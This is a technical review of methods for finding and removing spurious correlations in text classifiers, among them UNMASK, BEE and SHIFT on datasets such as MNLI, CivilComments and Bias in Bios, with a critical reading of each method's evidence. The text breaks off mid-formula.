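Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, look for spurious words by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They feed a word to the model on its own, take its representation, and list its neighbours, the words with the most similar representations. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" include "film" and "music". If every training review containing "movie" is negative, fine-tuning moves the word next to words like "disappointing" and "flawed".

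They turn this into a score with a reference classifier *f*\*, which gives the probability that a word belongs to one of the two labels. Let *N*ᵢ be the word's *i*-th nearest neighbour. The spurious score is the average change over the nearest 100:

$$
\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|f^*\!\left(N_i^{\text{before}}\right)-f^*\!\left(N_i^{\text{after}}\right)\right|
$$

The planted test used Amazon reviews filtered so that "book" appeared only in positive reviews and "movie" only in negative ones, and online comments filtered so that "people" appeared only in toxic ones. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points, compared with 0.09 after training on unfiltered data. "People" scored 28.7 compared with 2.8, and "film", which was not a planted word, scored 0.03 either way. The model relied on the planted words, since its accuracy on unfiltered Amazon reviews containing them was 53.3%, barely better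 than guessing.

This test is easier than the real problem because the reference classifier came from the unfiltered data. No such classifier exists for naturally biased data, so Chew and colleagues used the fine-tuned model. They scored every word in the vocabulary on three datasets, and human judges considered five or six of the top ten words spurious, and 40 to 53% of the top fifty. One of the words they considered spurious was "Canada" in the toxic-comment data, whose neighbours had changed from other countries to words like "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

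A precision of about half makes the list a useful shortlist for a person to read, but it doesn't verify that the words are confounds. A word that really does carry sentiment can also move towards similar words during fine-tuning. For film reviews, the judges accepted "not" and "problem", which could easily bear on the opinion. The experimenters didn't edit these words out to see whether the predictions changed, so the score is evidence only about how the model represents them. They tested whether the model relied on a word only for the words they had planted.

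A list of single words may also miss much of the confound. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, studied SNLI, where 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. They reweighted three datasets to even out the labels for thousands of words at once, then trained new models. These models were less biased towards the words' usual labels, but still showed strong evidence of the bias. The reweighting also strengthened the association between labels and two-word phrases. A model can therefore recover part of a single-word shortcut from combinations of words that show no association with the label when checked one at a time.

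### Proposing patterns and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, searches for such combinations. It uses a language model to propose patterns, then checks them against the data with statistical tests and against the classifier with edited examples.

MNLI and CivilComments suit this kind of test because earlier researchers found confounds in them. In MNLI, negation is correlated with the contradiction label, shared words with entailment, and a relatively long second sentence with neutral. In CivilComments, the known confound is the mention of identities.

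The search starts from 5,000 training examples with equal numbers of each label. GPT-4o reads them in batches without seeing the labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if necessary. On MNLI, this produced 625 proposals, of which 172 remained after duplicates and those with faulty code were removed.

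One of the survivors returns true if the second sentence contains a word from a list including "never", "no", "not" and "can't". The reported rates imply roughly these counts in the 1,500 sentence pairs that UNMASK sets aside for confirmation:

| | Negation word in second sentence | None |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 158 | 342 |
| Entailment or neutral | 139 | 861 |

If negation were unrelated to the label, we would expect about 99 of the 297 pairs with a negation word to be contradictions, but 158 are. The odds ratio is (158 × 861)/(342 × 139), or about 2.86. Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates the probability of getting a table at least this lopsided by chance.

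With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 such tests. If no pattern had any connection with any label, about 26 tests would still pass a 5% threshold by luck. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$
p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{516}\times 0.05
$$

UNMASK accepts the first *k* results, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to about 5%. Each pattern must pass on 70% of the sample and again on the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. UNMASK then groups patterns that often occur together, ranks them by a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps the top ten.

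The analysis so far has used only the data. The next step is to check how the classifier labels counterexamples, which here are pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Suppose BERT labels 20% of these pairs as contradictions, but only 5% of comparable pairs without a negation word. The difference suggests that BERT relies on negation words, although something else about the pairs that contain them could be causing it.

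UNMASK therefore has GPT-4o edit examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited pair without being told what it should be. For each accepted edit, UNMASK measures the shift in the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern:

$$
\Delta p_j=p\left(\text{contradiction}\mid x_j^{\text{edited}}\right)-p\left(\text{contradiction}\mid x_j\right)
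$$

A pattern counts as verified if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test gives *p* < 0.01. Removing the negation words from 421 pairs lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by 7.9 points on average, and the pattern met both criteria.

The edits are less precise than the procedure suggests. In Ravuru and Srivastava's printed example, the second sentence claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited sentence uses "cannot" and calls the style "unknown". "Cannot" is a negation, like "can't", but it isn't on the list, so the code returns false. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid this kind of substitution. The edit also removed three other patterns and two uses of "all" from the first sentence. The shift therefore measures the effect of the whole edit, and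 Ravuru and Srivastava accept that it is only an upper bound on each pattern's contribution.

The edits preserve meaning fairly well. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments had kept their labels. This is only one person's judgement, and an edit that keeps the label may still change how strong the evidence for it is.

### What UNMASK recovered on MNLI

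The ten patterns covered all three known confounds. UNMASK verified nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. The table lists five of the patterns, with their shifts for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
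| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in first; "no" or "none" in second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first; "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

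The last pattern was used earlier as an example of a strong correlation that neither model relied on, but the evidence for that is weak. Its average shift was larger than that of some patterns that passed, and nearly as large as that of negation words alone. It failed because only 27 usable pairs remained, which gave the test a power of 0.34, so the test would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. It is safer to conclude only that the test did not establish reliance. The three patterns verified only for BERT are better evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation, since RoBERTa's shifts on the same edits were below 3 points.

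They then used the patterns to retrain the classifiers. The best method for MNLI was a product of experts with extra weighting for each combination of pattern and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%, and untreated BERT was doing little else. The pairs that are not entailments are of three kinds, illustrated here with invented examples:

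| Trap | Example of a pair that is not an entailment | BERT, untreated | BERT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The judge was thanked by the lawyer. / The judge thanked the lawyer. | 9.5% | 55.5% |
| A run of words | The judge near the lawyer laughed. / The lawyer laughed. | 1.4% | 19.3% |
| A complete clause | If the judge left, the lawyer slept. / The judge left. | 5.3% | 34.7% |

The retrained model still got about four in five of the second kind wrong, and its accuracy on the first kind varied widely between training runs. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained 4.08 points.

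### What it recovered on CivilComments

UNMASK's patterns missed only two of the eight identities annotated in CivilComments, "male" and "female". GPT-4o may not have generated a list of gendered words, or the filters and the limit of ten may have removed it. Such a list is easy to write as code, so the form of the patterns doesn't explain the gap.

For comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. The top ten words were all insults and covered none of the identities. This is reasonable evidence that UNMASK can propose confounds even when other correlations in the data are stronger.

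All ten UNMASK patterns passed verification on both models, with BERT's probability of toxicity falling by 24 to 67 points. But the standard edits removed every pattern that occurred in a comment, so an edit meant to remove the name of a religion might also remove "idiot". A stricter version removed only the pattern being tested, and every pattern except interjections still passed for BERT.

Retraining the classifier's last layer on examples balanced by label and by the nine patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. Earlier work reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining and hand-labelled identities. Using single words instead gave 64.80%, or 68.19% when the candidate words also went through UNMASK's statistical tests. The language model's proposals gave 65.10% without those tests, so both the proposals and the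 tests seem to matter.

With a product of experts, the order reversed, and single words reached 69.34% while UNMASK's patterns reached only 65.96%. For all eight identities, UNMASK led to higher accuracy on non-toxic comments but lower accuracy on toxic ones than the average of the three simpler searches. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that UNMASK suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more heavily, so the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Averaged over all sixteen groups, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

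This result suggests that worst-group accuracy is an unreliable measure of recovery, because a repair can work quite well even if the named patterns are not the confound that the test measures. Ten insults that name no identity raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. On MNLI, single words can't express the overlap between two sentences, but training against them still raised accuracy on HANS to about 60.5% in a single run. UNMASK's patterns averaged 63.8% under the same product of experts.

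### Other explanations for the results

GPT-4o may have recognised these datasets. Researchers had published MNLI's overlap and negation biases years before GPT-4o was trained, and the link between identity words and toxicity is just as well known. A model trained on those papers could propose the right patterns from only a few examples. The prompt also helps, because its list of what the code may compute includes "set intersection for word overlap" and length ratios, and four of the ten MNLI patterns are of these two kinds.

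Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it proposed nine of the original ten patterns. This makes the method easier to reproduce, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because the second model may have been trained on the same papers and was given the same kind of prompt.

A pattern that the language model remembers from the literature still has to pass the statistical tests on the data, so prior knowledge would mostly inflate the number of known confounds that UNMASK finds, not the number of false ones. The search also found at least one pattern too odd to have come from the literature. One subset of RewardBench2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, favoured answers that named the houses from Harry Potter. A better test, which Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments don't include, would plant a new pattern in the data,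 as Bastings and colleagues did, and check whether the language model proposes it.

Ravuru and Srivastava report a case where they expected the method to find nothing. On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the statistical stage selected patterns such as the presence of "terrible" or "excellent", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test with edits, and none passed. The average shifts were 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. They take this as a sign that verification works, since sentiment words are part of the task and not a confound.

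But verification tests whether the classifier relies on a pattern, and a sentiment classifier should rely on sentiment words. A simpler explanation is that reviewers express their opinion more than once. If "terrible" is removed from "a terrible film, dull and badly acted", the review is still plainly negative. The edit also has to preserve the label, so if "terrible" was the only negative word, GPT-4o must express the same opinion in another way. In both cases, the prediction should hardly change, even if the model depends entirely on sentiment words.

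One of their results fits this explanation. When they erased the directions for eight of the IMDB patterns from BERT's activations, accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. They attribute the drop to erasing too much of what the model knows about sentiment, which is quite possible, and they ran the experiment only once. Still, the drop suggests that the model relies on this information, even though removing one pattern from the text has almost no effect. An unintended factor with many redundant signs, such as a political slant, could escape UNMASK for the same reason.

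The RewardBench2 search had no target model, so it found only correlations in the data, such as a tendency for preferred answers to be shorter in one subset.

None of the 95 candidate patterns for one subset of RewardBench2 was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the subset may contain no surface correlation, or may contain one that their code couldn't express. They list topic, style and meaning among the things UNMASK can't detect. It probably can't detect the malice in the insecure-code dataset either, because the malice lies in why someone would write the code that way, and a test for particular words or counts is unlikely to capture that.

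## Reading named concepts from a classifier's weights

UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can check, and methods based on mistakes need counterexamples. BEE looks for the unintended factor in a classifier's weights, which training changes even when the dataset contains no counterexamples. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under the name WASP. The revised version of the paper, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026), renamed it BEE and extended it to medical notes.

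### From class names to suspicious words

BEE uses a text encoder, a model that turns a piece of text into a vector called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the encoder can embed single words as well as whole comments. BEE keeps the encoder frozen and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier has one weight vector per class and picks the class whose weight vector is most similar to the text's embedding. All the vectors have length 1, so their similarity is their dot product.

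Each weight vector starts as the embedding of its class's name. Before training, the classifier would therefore mark an email as urgent if its embedding were closer to "urgent" than to "not urgent". Training then moves the weights. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, an email with embedding *x* and correct label *y* changes the weights *w*ₖ of class *k* in proportion to

$$
\left(\mathbb{1}[y=k]-p_k\right)x
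$$

where the first term is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₖ is the probability the classifier gives to *k*. So an urgent email pulls the "urgent" weights towards its own embedding and pushes the "not urgent" weights away from it. If most urgent emails mention Monday, these pulls add up in the direction of "Monday".

The same thing happens in the filtered set of 900 emails, where a classifier that follows the Monday rule makes no mistakes for other methods to examine. But the urgent emails also have urgency in common, so the weights move towards words like "immediately" too. The weights don't show which of the two is the shortcut, so BEE uses a filter to separate them.

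To get candidate names, BEE runs a keyword extractor over the dataset and keeps the 256 top-ranked phrases at each of two length limits, three words and five. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, then removes the candidates that are related to a class, and WordNet, a database of word meanings, helps to catch any that it missed. BEE scores each remaining concept *c* for each class *k*:

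$$
s_k(c)=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot M(c)
$$

Here *M*(*c*) is the embedding of the concept, and the second term is its lowest similarity to any class's weights. We can compare a concept with the weights because both are vectors in the encoder's space. The singular vectors of a weight update, by contrast, have no ready-made set of words to compare them with.

The table shows how this might look for the emails, with invented numbers.

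| Concept | Similarity to "urgent" weights | Similarity to "not urgent" weights | Score for "urgent" | Same score before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| hospital | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| invoice | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| server | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| lunch | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A concept closer to the "not urgent" weights would score zero here and appear on that class's list instead.

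To choose the cut-off, BEE smooths the sorted scores with a moving average, draws a straight line from the first score to the last, and stops where the scores fall furthest below the line. Without the smoothing, the line in this example would pass through 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. The scores are below it by 0, 0.04, 0.07, 0.04 and 0, so BEE would keep the first three concepts. This rule finds a bend in the curve but doesn't test for significance. Scores from a classifier with no shortcut would usually have a bend too, and BEE would still report the concepts up to that point.

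Another problem is that the score uses only the final weights, although Păduraru and colleagues motivate the method by how the weights drift during training. "Hospital" comes second even though training hardly changed its score, as the last column of the table shows, because the word was already closer to "urgent" than to "not urgent". Subtracting each word's score from before fine-tuning would leave 0.21 for "Monday" and 0.01 for "hospital", which is closer to what the model learned from the fine-tuning data.

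The research group's explanation, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, gives a different score, which subtracts the concept's highest similarity to any *other* class. The two versions give the same positive scores when there are two classes, but can differ sharply when there are more. If "Monday" had a similarity of 0.33 to "urgent", 0.32 to "important" and 0.11 to "routine", its score for "urgent" would be 0.22 with the paper's version and 0.01 with the other. The paper's version can therefore pick up a concept that two classes share, while the other requires the concept to be specific to one class.

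### Accuracy on CivilComments

Păduraru and colleagues tested the method on text with CivilComments, using "offensive" and "non-offensive" as the class names. They evaluated the concepts by adding them to prompts and by discouraging a classifier from using them.

The first test involved no training on the comments beyond the search for concepts. The encoder embeds each comment and compares it with a prompt for each class, initially just the class name. Păduraru and colleagues replaced the class names with prompts that combined each class with each concept, such as "an offensive comment about hypocrisy", and used only the best match for each class. A comment about hypocrisy can then match a prompt for either class, so its topic should matter less. Worst-group accuracy rose from 33.1% to 53.2%, but average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.0%.

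It is unclear how much of the gain came from finding the right concepts, because the enriched prompts are also longer, more numerous and more like descriptions of a comment than the bare class names. Using the top 30 candidates for each class instead of BEE's cut-off still raised worst-group accuracy to 46.9%, about two-thirds of the gain. The new prompts may also have made the encoder favour one label more than before, which would help some groups at the expense of others and could explain the fall in average accuracy. A control with random concepts in the same prompts would help separate these explanations, but the reported comparison for CivilComments doesn't include one.

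The second test did include such a control. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from the training data, then trained a linear classifier with an extra penalty for each concept *b* that BEE had found:

$$
\frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k\cdot M(b)-\bar{s}_b\right)^2
$$

where *N* is the number of classes, τ is a fixed scale and *s̄*ᵦ is the average similarity of the classes' weights to the concept. The penalty is zero when every class's weights are equally similar to the concept, so that the concept no longer favours any class.

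| Training without counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.6% | 49.9% |
| GroupDRO | 18.7% | 50.2% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 19.1% | 50.8% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 31.3% | 57.5% |

GroupDRO uses bias labels to focus training on the group with the highest loss. It did no better than ordinary training here, as we would expect without counterexamples. The penalty on BEE's concepts improved both measures, which is evidence that information in the weights can help even when reweighting the data can't. The repaired classifier was still poor, since guessing randomly between two labels would get 50% right.

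The random concepts came from the same filtered pool, so penalising just any class-neutral words doesn't explain the gain. But this control is weak, because the classifier may barely use a random concept. In the email example, the two similarities for "Monday" are each 0.11 from their average, while those for "lunch" are each 0.01 from theirs. The penalty on "Monday" is therefore 121 times as large, and a penalty on "lunch" would hardly alter the classifier. The result supports the claim that BEE finds concepts the classifier uses. To support the claim that these concepts are spurious, the control would have to penalise concepts that score as highly but clearly belong to the task.

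The paper doesn't define the groups behind its CivilComments figures, so those figures may not be comparable with the worst-group accuracies of earlier methods.

### The words on the list

CivilComments has a known confound, the mention of demographic identities, so we can check whether BEE found it. These are the seven entries on its list for "offensive" and the first seven for "non-offensive".

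| "Offensive" | Score | "Non-offensive" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypocrisy | 0.047 | allowing | 0.073 |
| troll | 0.036 | work | 0.070 |
| silly | 0.030 | made | 0.069 |
| hate | 0.014 | talk | 0.069 |
| silly how do you study | 0.003 | none are needed | 0.067 |
| spite | 0.003 | check | 0.067 |
| kid you have the absolute | 0.002 | helping keep the present | 0.065 |

None of the eight annotated identities appears here or among the other 35 entries for "non-offensive", whereas UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight. The closest entry is "built at that parish", on the non-offensive list. It might reflect a real association, since toxic comments that mention Christians were the group the ordinary classifier did worst on in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but one odd phrase is very weak evidence.

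"Troll", "hate" and "silly" are arguably part of the intended task. Calling someone a troll is usually an insult, and a classifier that gave the word no weight would be worse at recognising offensive comments. "Hypocrisy" is a better candidate for a confound, because people can discuss hypocrisy without insulting anyone. In Chew and colleagues' toxic-comment data, "Canada" had moved towards "hypocrisy" as well as other words, so "hypocrisy" seems to occur often in hostile comments.

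The scores in the non-offensive list fall only from 0.073 to 0.057 over 42 entries, and even the lowest is higher than the top score for "offensive". "Small", "new", "rest" and "attempt" are unlikely to all be separate shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the "non-offensive" weights are closer to ordinary prose in general, which would give almost any neutral word a positive score. Subtracting the average score over all the candidates might show which words stand out.

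The identity terms could be missing from the final lists for at least three reasons. The keyword extractor may not have proposed them, the filter may have removed them, or the classifier's weights may not have linked them to either class. Readers can't tell which from the final lists. But the score is defined for any word, so the experimenters could have computed it for "Muslim" or "female" directly. A high score would have shown that the weights contained the confound and that an earlier step had dropped the terms.

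By this standard, recovery failed on CivilComments, even though worst-group accuracy improved in both tests. UNMASK's experiments showed the same mismatch between success at naming a confound and success at repairing a model.

### Shortcuts in chest X-ray notes

Paduraru and colleagues also applied BEE to notes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with their reports. They say it exposed clinical shortcuts that lead to dangerous false negatives, in which the classifier misses disease.

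Medical notes could provide clearer confounds than online comments do. If BEE listed a stock phrase such as "chest examination", experimenters could test whether the classifier relies on it by adding it to notes that describe disease and counting how many more the classifier missed. The phrase describes a procedure rather than a finding, so adding it shouldn't make a disease less likely. They would also need to try a neutral phrase of the same length, because any inserted phrase may shift the classifier's output a little by diluting the rest of the note. This test could support the method's precision, but it wouldn't measure how many shortcuts BEE had missed.

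### The filter decides what is relevant

BEE needs task labels for training and for deciding when to stop, but no bias labels. The filter judges what is spurious by deciding, without using the trained weights, whether a concept is related to a class. This is fairly easy when the class is a kind of object, but offensiveness has no such clear boundary. Whether "hate" is a sign of an offensive comment or a topic that happens to accompany offensive comments depends on the policy the classifier is meant to apply, which the class name "offensive" doesn't specify.

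A developer can cross out a word that belongs to the task if the filter wrongly keeps it, but won't notice a real confound that the filter has removed. A language model might well remove "Monday" on the grounds that days of the week indicate deadlines, leaving a list that looks clean. Publishing the rejected candidates with their scores would make such mistakes much easier to catch.

Applying the penalty automatically makes the first kind of mistake harmful too, because the penalty applies equally to "hate" and "hypocrisy" and would discourage the classifier from using evidence of real hostility. Someone has to read the list before using it to repair a model, so the method is much less automatic than it first appears.

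### From a linear classifier to a fine-tuned model

BEE trains its own linear classifier on the data used to fine-tune a language model, rather than inspecting the fine-tuned model's weights. It lists concepts that were useful to that classifier given one encoder's embeddings, so it is closer to an audit of the dataset than of the model.

Full fine-tuning can lead to different shortcuts because it changes the embeddings. It might strengthen a feature that the frozen encoder barely represents, such as the number of words two sentences share. The model might also learn to use the intended feature where a linear classifier had to rely on the topic. Chew and colleagues' experiment with "movie" showed that a word's neighbours can change considerably during fine-tuning, so a concept's original embedding may be a poor guide to how the fine-tuned model represents it.

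Paduraru and colleagues report that the spurious features persist after full fine-tuning and also transfer to other models, but their evidence for this comes from image models. Adding firemen to generated pictures of peafowl lowered the accuracy of dozens of image classifiers from about 100% to between 4.6% and 99.7%, depending on the classifier. A concept on BEE's list is therefore worth testing for in a particular model, but that model may not rely on it.

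Other work suggests that a classifier's weights can reveal whether it relies on a known, suspected factor. In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026) compared the weights of a classifier for a medical condition with those of classifiers for metadata such as scanner type, and detected a shortcut they had planted. But training the metadata classifiers requires metadata labels, which serve as bias labels here.

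For text, the most useful check would be to train a linear classifier and a fully fine-tuned model on the same data and see whether they learn the same shortcut. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a suitable design, in which the training texts are either Spanish code or English prose, so language and type of text always go together. The test texts are Spanish prose and English code, which show whether a classifier relies on the language or the type of text. If linear classifiers and fine-tuned models usually relied on the same feature across many such pairs, BEE's lists would be a reasonable guide to what a fine-tuned language model relies on.

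## Gender in professional biographies, found with sparse features

BEE can only identify confounds that its keyword extractor proposes. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) instead takes its candidates from the language model's activations, which it breaks into features with sparse autoencoders. A person then inspects the features that influence the classifier and removes those irrelevant to the task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a confound known in advance.

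The data came from Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled with occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had no counterexamples, like the 900 filtered emails. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Marks and colleagues averaged the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, over all the tokens of each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They froze the language model instead of fine-tuning it, so only the classifier could learn the shortcut.

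### Finding the features that affect the classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for the embeddings and for three places in each layer of the model. Each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. It rewrites an activation *x* as

$$
x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)
$$

where *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the feature is present, *b* is a constant and ε(*x*) is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Because the sum includes the error, it equals *x* exactly, and substituting it for *x* leaves the classifier's output unchanged. But an experimenter can now set one *f*ᵢ to zero and see what happens.

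The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is zero:

$$
\text{effect}_i=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x),\qquad m(x)=-\log p(\text{correct label}\mid x)
$$

Suppose the classifier gives a female nurse's biography a 95% probability of "nurse", and removing a feature that responds to "she" lowers this to 80%. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.22, so the feature's effect is 0.17. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is −*f*ᵢ ∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ, which is gradient times input applied to features instead of words. They used integrated gradients, which is more accurate, with ten steps between the feature's actual value and zero.

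They summed each feature's effects over the tokens in each biography, averaged those sums across biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average effect exceeded 0.1. This step estimates which features the classifier relies on, but it doesn't separate the confound, gender, from the task, since features for nursing also affect the output.

### Reading the features

To sort the 67 features, a person looks at the passages of ordinary text that activate each one most, and at the words whose probability changes most when that feature is removed from the language model. Marks and colleagues ablated a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names, and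 set all 55 to zero whenever the classifier ran.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
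| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Half the test biographies fit the training pattern and half break it, so we can work out the accuracy on each half from the first two columns. The original classifier got 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses right, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. Ablating the 55 features changed these accuracies to 92.5% and 84.5%. The classifier did slightly worse on people who fit the pattern and far better on people who don't, as we would expect if it could no longer use gender as a shortcut.

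Retraining the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses raised the figures to 95.1% and 91.1%. Most of the gender information was gone from the activations, so the classifier had to fit the labels using what remained, which was mostly about profession. Retraining can therefore fix a classifier even when the dataset has no counterexamples, once someone has removed the confound from the model's activations.

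The same procedure worked less well at first on the language model Gemma-2-2B, where 43 of 46 features seemed irrelevant to profession. Ablating them lowered gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, but worst-group accuracy was still 50.0%, so the ablation must have removed information about profession too. Retraining on the biased data raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 93.1% for training on balanced data.

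### What the comparisons establish

To check their judgements, Marks and colleagues also chose features using gender labels. From the same 67, they ablated the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower than with the features chosen by hand. A feature can help predict both gender and profession, and this method ignores how much ablating it harms profession prediction.

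Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were highly informative. But any two sets of 55 features chosen from the same 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely. The person's contribution was to pick the 12 features to keep. A stricter test of that contribution would ablate many random sets of 55 and compare the results.

They also tried the method with neurons, the individual entries of the activation vectors, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but also on tokens in any sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether a neuron like that carried gender or profession. When they used gender labels to choose 55 neurons instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. Interpretability is therefore only part of the problem, and gender and profession seem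 to share so many neurons that it is hard to remove one without the other.

Machine-learning researchers rated the 30 most influential features in the biography task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons and 52.8 for randomly chosen features. The raters often mistakenly described features by topic and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, so people might mistake a grammatical confound for a harmless topic.

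For comparison, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier without sparse features. Its only inputs were measures of how similar each biography was to each of 20 keywords they chose for the intended task, including "triage", "hospital", "tenure" and "grant". Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%. Describing the task with keywords therefore achieves much of the improvement, but it doesn't reveal that gender was the problem. SHIFT does, because anyone who reads its list of features will notice how many are about women and men.

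### The person as a source of supervision

SHIFT uses no bias labels, and the person applying it doesn't need to suspect gender beforehand, but they do need to know that the labels are supposed to mean "professor" and "nurse". "Man" and "woman" would fit the training labels just as well, so the person has to use their own judgement in place of the missing examples of female professors and male nurses.

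With professions, most of the judgements are easy. A feature for words like "caring" and "compassionate" would be harder to judge, because it might reflect what nurses do or how people write about women. Two careful readers could disagree, and the method can't settle the disagreement, but it does narrow it to a single feature whose effect they can measure.

Marks and colleagues sorted the features themselves, and they had chosen the dataset because it confounds gender with profession, so the experiment doesn't test whether someone can discover a confound they hadn't thought of. A fairer test would be to give the 67 features to people who knew only the intended task and ask them what had gone wrong. They would probably succeed here, because many of the features detect "he" or a woman's name, but a subtler confound could be much harder to recognise.

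### Was gender too easy?

An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features are in the embedding layer, which represents each token without its context. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

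The post also reports results from deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts. A linear classifier trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, which equals SHIFT with retraining. That classifier used an early layer of Pythia-70M. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave only 86.5%. With a different model, a classifier trained on the token embeddings alone still reached 92.7%.

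Deleting the words requires knowing that gender is the confound, so this result doesn't make SHIFT redundant as a way to find confounds. For discovery, SHIFT should be compared with a list of the words most strongly associated with each label. In a training set of male professors and female nurses, "he" and "she" would be near the top of that list, and a person could read it as easily as a list of features. UNMASK could also express "contains a female pronoun" in a line of code. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that sparse features can reveal confounds that simpler methods would miss.

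According to the post, the problem is the dataset rather than the method. It describes later results on harder datasets as promising but those settings as fairly artificial too. It suggests that researchers try to separate factors that are much closer together, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person. No list of words would capture that difference, so sparse features would have a chance to show an advantage.

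### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the inspection. They first ranked the features by their contribution to a linear classifier. For feature *a* and concept *c*, the score is

$$
I(a,c)=(d_a\cdot P)\left(\bar a_{\text{pos}}-\bar a_{\text{neg}}\right)
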